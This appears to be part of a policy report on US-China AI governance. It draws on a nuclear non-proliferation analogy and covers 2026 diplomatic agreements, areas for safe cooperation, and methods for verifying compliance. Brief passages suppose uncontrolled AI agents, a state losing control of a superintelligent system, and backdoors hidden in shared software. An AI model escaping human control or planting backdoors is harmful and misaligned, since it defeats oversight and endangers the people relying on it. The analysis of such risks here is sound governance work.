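In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a vast increase in the number of nuclear-armed states within a decade. There are nine today, although about 40 countries could build the weapons. Stafford and Trager partly credit the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty for this gap, and they read the treaty as a technology-sharing bargain. In this comparison, civil nuclear technology corresponds to basic AI and nuclear weapons to transformative AI.

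By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the Non-Proliferation Treaty should ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Many of those states objected to being permanently divided from the nuclear powers. Some could build a bomb within a few years, and they insisted on guaranteed access to civil nuclear technology. The superpowers began revising the draft in the second half of 1967, and Article IV of the final treaty commits all parties to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager see this as an example of the Goldilocks effect, because some states were close enough to a bomb to make the superpowers offer something, but most were far enough away to accept it.

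Dane Swango, who has studied the American side of the negotiations, rejects the idea that the treaty was such a bargain. *Forum on "The Origins of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime"* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015) describes two of Swango's objections. Civil technology mainly attracted states that didn't already have it, but Washington was worried about other states. The United States was also already helping countries with civil technology, and didn't limit that help to those that joined the treaty. Other tools, such as alliances and the threat of sanctions, may have done more to prevent the spread of weapons.

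Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of technology was essential to getting the treaty accepted, whatever Washington intended. This answers only part of the objection, since the laggard in their model holds back to avoid losing access to technology. If a state can get the same help without joining, the offer may make the treaty more popular, but it doesn't enforce compliance.

The record of who joined is also mixed. The US Congress's audit office counted 114 parties by July 1980 (GAO 1980). Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil were all outside the treaty, and the first four either already had nuclear weapons or later acquired them. This supports Swango's point about the states that mattered most. It also roughly matches what the model implies for laggards that are too close to the prize to give it up.

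The treaty worked more like the model after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. According to NTI, the test led the United States to press for the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporters coordinate their rules, and helped bring about a stricter American export law in 1978. *Supply to Deny* (Gibbons 2019) finds that most major suppliers began making their help conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements. Case studies of governments' decisions suggest this persuaded some states to join the treaty. The change took time, though. The Suppliers Group did not require international safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear facilities until 1992.

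### Did civil technology spread the bomb?

A technology-sharing bargain would defeat its purpose if the shared technology helped laggards build what they had promised to give up. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received this help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying power reactors raised the risk.

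*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) finds that receiving "sensitive assistance" raised a state's risk of acquiring nuclear weapons by more than 700 percent. This category covers weapon design, weapons-grade material, and plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. It excludes ordinary reactors and scientific exchanges, which are closer to what the treaty promises. The estimate also rests on few cases. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period studied, and three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive assistance.

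Nicholas Miller argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had such programmes and never pursued a bomb. Of the countries that pursued one after 1954, only five had already started an energy programme, and only Argentina already had a working power reactor.

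Miller gives two reasons. An energy programme brings inspectors, foreign suppliers and attention from intelligence agencies, so a secret weapons programme is harder to hide. It also makes sanctions more damaging. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel for the most common type of reactor. The first effect is missing from Stafford and Trager's model, in which sharing technology doesn't help expose cheating. The second resembles the threat to end the deal in that model, but is stronger, since a country can keep using knowledge it has received but can't run a reactor without fuel.

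These findings conflict less than they seem to, because aid agreements, sensitive transfers and domestic energy programmes are different things. All three studies are also observational, and countries already interested in a bomb may seek more nuclear help, while those with no interest in one may be readier to sign the treaty. The safest conclusion is that the type of technology matters a great deal, and that help is less dangerous when it comes with inspections and the supplier can cut it off.

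One difference between the model and the nuclear case helps explain why aid could backfire. In the model, the race ends when the leader finds transformative AI, so it doesn't matter that shared discoveries also bring the laggard closer to it. When the treaty was signed, the leaders already had nuclear weapons, and a laggard could still gain a great deal by building its own. Stafford and Trager treat this difference as a simplification that doesn't change the basic strategy. But if the first country to reach transformative AI doesn't gain a lasting advantage, the nuclear case may be the better guide, and shared technology could eventually help the laggard reach transformative AI too.

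### Where AI differs

A technology-sharing bargain requires something useful that is reasonably safe to hand over. In nuclear technology, the most dangerous steps, enrichment and plutonium extraction, are fairly distinct from running a power station, but AI has no equally clear dividing line. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that almost all modern AI systems use the same basic algorithms and techniques. Any sufficiently capable system is therefore likely to have both civilian and military uses.

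The leader must also be able to withhold what it offers. Software and data are relatively easy to copy, share and steal. Ordinary people also use AI every day on ordinary devices, whereas only specialists handle nuclear materials. A laggard that can get the leader's discoveries anyway has little reason to give up research in exchange for them. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that AI advances spread quickly across borders, but note that governments can slow the spread with export controls and limits on academic collaboration.

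Inspection would be harder too. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the IAEA mostly monitors regional powers, and that great powers have never accepted equally intrusive inspections. Cyber weapons are a particular problem because they may be worthless once a rival knows about them, whereas inspectors can count explosives without making them less useful. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find no clear case of major powers restricting development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They still think a non-proliferation regime may be a necessary foundation for governing AI, although it may work less well than it has for nuclear weapons.

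Private companies make a bargain harder to carry out. Stafford and Trager count a company's discoveries as the state's if the state has better access to them than its rival does. But a government with access to a discovery may not be able to give it away. The leader's government would have to make its companies hand valuable research to foreign competitors, or compensate them for it. Nuclear exporters at least earned money from the technology they supplied, but in the 1970s West German and French suppliers used sensitive technology and looser safeguards to win customers, as Gavin and colleagues describe. If an AI laggard could likewise turn to another supplier, the leader's threat to stop sharing would be much weaker.

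A deal that suits both rivals may not suit everyone else. Stafford and Trager write that, for the most dangerous technologies, a complete ban on some research might be better for humanity than a deal that lets the leader continue. Other technologies may benefit the rest of the world so much that slowing progress does more harm than good.

Many governments outside the race seem to care more about getting AI's benefits than about its risks. According to Stanford University research on AI sovereignty, debates in middle powers and emerging economies are mainly about dependence on foreign companies and access to technology. Large shared risks such as rogue AI often seem remote to these countries. Their governments could see a bargain between the two leading powers as an attempt by those powers to keep AI for themselves, much as many non-nuclear states saw the first draft of the Non-Proliferation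 Treaty.

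## Turning the models into agreements between the United States and China

Neither the United States nor China has proposed a technology-sharing bargain. So far they have an official dialogue on AI, a plan for an emergency channel and a spoken understanding about military uses. Researchers at GovAI and at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where Trager now works, have proposed going further. Their ideas suggest that the two countries could first build confidence, then choose a safe area of cooperation, agree on standards and check that both sides keep to them.

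### What the two governments have agreed

Official talks on AI were first held in Geneva in May 2024 and restarted in 2026. Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that at a summit in Beijing that May, the two sides planned a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. In September, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the preparatory talks left out chip export controls.

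The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific about military AI but gave two versions of the understanding, both reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). One was that humans must be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and the other was that no "major" military operation may start without a human. The first would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might not. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

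Trump and Xi have both rejected calls from the US technology industry to slow AI development, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). But they disagreed about regulation in Shenzhen, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Building confidence

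The incident channel is a confidence-building measure, meaning that it makes rivals less likely to misread each other without limiting what either may build. Bessent said the talks behind it covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state groups using AI for cyber or biological attacks (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). A government that suffers such an incident could mistake it for a deliberate attack by its rival. A prompt warning might prevent retaliation even if the two governments trust each other very little.

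Stafford's models offer little guidance on hotlines. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a disaster ends the game, so there is nothing left to warn about. In *The IAEA Solution*, an accident can expose secret research and end the deal. If the United States and China ever agreed to limit some kind of research, a state that reported an accident might therefore be revealing a violation, so it would have a reason to keep quiet. Setting up a hotline before any such limits exist avoids this problem for now. If the two sides later agree to limits, they might have to promise that a prompt report would not by itself end the agreement.

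They also need common definitions. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese State Council's version of the September text calls it AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The difference could matter, because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. Depending on the definition, a limit on superintelligence could cover every chatbot or no existing system. Unofficial talks have done some of the groundwork. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes a US-China dialogue in which each side published three reports on AI terminology.

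Joint declarations are easier to get than binding limits. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* explains that neither side's restraint depended on the other's, because each thought the policy wise for its own reasons. They negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. In Stafford's terms, both states already preferred to wait. The declaration may reassure each side about the other, but it gives neither a reason to hold back if automating these decisions starts to look advantageous.

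Regular contact has other uses. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis, which fits Ding's finding that experts pass on complex safety knowledge through repeated contact. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former US officials appeal more to US self-interest, arguing that talks show Washington something of China's advances and vulnerabilities. But if each side treats the talks as a chance to gather intelligence, both will send people who say little.

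### Choosing a safe area of cooperation

The fullest guide to what rivals could safely work on together is Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. Its 22 authors include Trager and others at Oxford, and one researcher at GovAI. Stafford is not among them. They consider four risks:

- Safety research could make AI more capable everywhere. Training models on human feedback, for example, makes them both safer and more useful.
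- It could help the rival more than it helps the leader.
- It could reveal other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid or networks.
- A partner could use its access to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then apply these risks to four kinds of work.

| Area | Why cooperation might be safe | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | They confirm claims that a state has already made, so they reveal little about how to build AI | Inspectors may learn about chips and security systems, or a partner may build in a way to fake compliance |
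| Shared protocols | They write down what both sides already know, and nobody needs access to the other's systems | Each side may push for standards that favour its own companies |
| Shared infrastructure | All partners can watch how the others use it | Computing power and software for safety research can also serve capability research |
| Evaluations | Measuring a model does not directly improve it | Techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities can raise its performance, and tests of hacking skill may reveal secrets |

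Bucknall and colleagues favour the first two areas. Verification is appealing partly because states can decide beforehand how much it reveals. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Developing verification tools in the open, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw, would make backdoors harder to hide. The paper judges risk qualitatively and does not estimate how much safety each kind of cooperation would bring, so it can't show that the least risky areas are also the most useful.

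It also leaves out risk compensation. Stafford's work suggests asking whether a shared method would encourage a state to deploy something it is now holding back. Verification would not, because checking a claim about a system doesn't make the system safer to use. Evaluations might, depending on the system. The United States and China already release powerful general-purpose models to the public, so better tests of those models are unlikely to end any restraint. Joint work on making automated military decisions more reliable could end restraint, because both governments say they are holding back in that area.

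The official plans come close to the line that Bucknall and colleagues draw. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Discussing who tests a model, when, and what happens if it fails would count as protocol work. Sharing techniques for bringing out dangerous abilities would be much more sensitive.

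### Agreeing standards

Incident reporting is the obvious place to start, since the planned channel needs rules anyway. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a common definition of an AI incident and rules for how serious an incident must be before a state reports it, what the report should contain and who should receive it. They also suggest standards for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who steals the weights has the model. The two countries could agree on methods of protection while keeping their own security arrangements secret, as countries already do with encryption standards.

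In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues propose a much larger arrangement, in which states create an International AI Organization that certifies whole jurisdictions instead of individual companies or AI systems. The organisation would check whether a government's rules and oversight meet an international minimum, and the government would regulate the companies on its territory.

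The organisation would have no power to punish anyone, so enforcement would be up to its members. They would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to export specialised chips to those jurisdictions. Certification could require a state to adopt both bans, so each new member would add to the pressure on non-members. The proposal borrows from the international bodies that regulate aviation and shipping and combat money laundering.

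Stafford's models treat each state as a single decision-maker. Certification addresses this weakness by making governments answerable for what their companies do. It also rewards compliance with market access, so the leader in the race doesn't have to give away its discoveries. But the threat of exclusion works best against countries that depend on foreign markets. The United States and China are the largest markets, and if either stayed out, smaller countries would have to choose which of them to stop trading with.

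The United States might not currently qualify. According to Brown, Bessent described the government's reviews of new models as voluntary, although the administration reserves the right to intervene if a company proceeds despite safety concerns. The plan also covers only civilian AI, which leaves out the one subject on which the two leaders have reportedly reached an understanding.

Countries outside the race will want something in return for adopting these standards. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025) lists three things that richer countries could share: resources for developing AI, such as computing power; access to finished AI systems; and some of the money made from AI. The reasons it gives for sharing them are to support development, to give countries more control over their technological future, and to serve foreign policy goals, including wider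 participation in agreements.

These options differ in how much power they transfer. Computing power can help a country build its own dangerous systems, whereas a supplier can cut off access to an online service at any time. Access is therefore a safer reward, but it makes the recipient dependent on the supplier, which many of these countries are trying to avoid. As with payments in *The IAEA Solution*, a country that receives only access or money also gains no way to punish a supplier that changes its mind.

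### Checking compliance

Stafford and Trager expected that a rival could probably detect large-scale cheating but might miss smaller violations. Later technical work broadly supports this. RAND's *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six largely independent ways to monitor AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Using several together would make cheating harder, because a state would have to defeat all of them. But many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested.

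Bucknall and colleagues say that methods for verifying the use of computing power are at an early stage and must withstand physical tampering. Researchers have worked for several decades on mathematical proofs that software behaves as intended, but these proofs can't yet handle large language models or autonomous agents.

| Claim | Can a rival government check it? |
|---|---|
| A released model has a certain ability | Often, by testing the model, although tests can miss abilities |
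| A country has built a very large data centre | Usually, from construction and energy use |
| A training run used no more than an agreed amount of computing power | Not reliably without new monitoring technology |
| A developer trained its model only on certain data | Experimental methods exist |
| An unreleased model lacks a dangerous ability | Only if the developer gives access |
| A person approved a military action | No established method |

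The last row matters most for the Shenzhen understanding. Military commanders are unlikely to let a rival inspect the systems they would use in a war, and an inspector who saw a person press a button still couldn't tell whether that person had made a real decision. A limit on very large training runs would be far easier to check, but the published outcomes of the talks give no sign that the two governments have discussed one.

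### What the models imply for the present gap

Stafford's papers contain no estimates for the United States and China, so the application that follows is this report's own.

Most public evidence puts the United States ahead, but the size of its lead is uncertain. In May 2026 Bessent said China was "substantially behind" but had a very advanced industry (The Star, *Bessent to CNBC*, 2026). In October he said many Chinese models were 80 or 90 percent as powerful as American ones. He has also said that China is probably many years behind in chips. Bessent is not a neutral judge, because he belongs to the government that wants to preserve this lead. Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected Chinese models to match the American frontier models of May 2026 soon. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) shows a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, leading those whose weights anyone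 can download. China therefore looks like a capable laggard, the kind that gambles in *Safety Not Guaranteed* if enmity is high enough.

The models can't turn this evidence into a level of danger. Even if Bessent's figures are right, enmity is 0.9 and the better performer always wins, the leader's safety still depends on the unit used to measure the capability gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues calculate that safety by dividing the gap by enmity, and they define one unit as the capability a state must give up to become completely safe.

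- If complete safety would cost the leader all its capability, the gap is 0.1 to 0.2 units, and the risk of disaster is between 78 and 89 percent.
- If complete safety would cost a tenth of its capability, the same gap is 1 to 2 units. The leader can be completely safe and still win, so the risk is zero.

Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. Nobody can measure enmity, low-tech performance, decisiveness, the risk of disaster from each kind of deployment, or the number of discoveries between today's systems and transformative AI either. Benchmark scores measure performance, but the gap in Stafford's models is in technical knowledge, which includes knowing how to use a system safely. The scores also exclude unreleased systems.

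The models are more useful for testing arguments that officials make. Bessent said in May that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of the American lead. *The IAEA Solution* supports half of this argument, since it finds that a bigger lead makes the laggard keener on a deal but the leader less keen. In the same week as the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened chip controls, including on Chinese customers who rent computing power in other countries. That is consistent with a leader that sees little need to bargain, although it could equally reflect a belief that China wouldn't keep its side of a deal.

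Those controls also affect what the United States could offer in trade. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence, and Bessent says China has ordered few of them while it develops its own. If so, chips may already be a weak incentive. Rented computing power is in one respect the closest thing in AI to reactor fuel, because the supplier can cut it off at once and may be able to see how customers use it. Washington slows China's progress by restricting these rentals, but it also gives up a form of trade to which it could have attached conditions.

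### Whether a decisive lead would be safer

Many American officials and AI executives would rather win the AI race than bargain with China. Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth 2026: *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*), and in November he described the lead of American companies as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On this view, a comfortable lead gives the leader time to be careful, while cooperation helps the rival catch up. There is some precedent for the concern about cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues note that joint ventures with American firms gave China's technology industry a significant boost.

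In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire recommends combining targeted dialogue with maximum pressure. McGuire led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden.

Stafford's model gives this view conditional support, because a laggard far enough behind may give up. But the laggard in that model can only wait or deploy. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, adds the possibility that it attacks. The paper starts from the assumptions of those who want to race, namely that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. If so, a rival that is about to lose has reason to sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres before the project succeeds. It might expect to keep the attack limited by using cyber operations or conventional weapons. The leader escapes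 this danger only if the rival doesn't understand what is at stake, doesn't know about the project or thinks it can still win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

Katzke and Futerman describe two more dangers. A system powerful enough to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. If the state kept control, whoever directed the system would have enough power to overwhelm democratic checks at home.

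They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if it believes the other will also hold back. Suppose, for illustration, that a state loses nothing if both sides hold back, 5 if it races, and 10 if it holds back while its rival races. It should then hold back if it is at least 50 percent sure that the rival will. If it would lose 20 by being left behind, it needs to be 75 percent sure. Better verification can provide that confidence. In a prisoner's dilemma, verification would not be enough, because a state would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

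The argument is strongest against people who share its assumptions, since someone who expects AI to shift military power gradually has less reason to fear a sudden defeat or a preventive attack. Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That was doubtful in 2024 and looks more doubtful now that private companies sell their most capable models to the public and train the next ones with the same kinds of chips.

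Their conclusion does not require the United States to give up its lead. They say a country can try to stay ahead in technology without racing to superintelligence. A government could therefore keep its export controls and still negotiate a limit on the largest training runs, if it could convince its rival that the controls were not meant to win the race both had agreed to stop.
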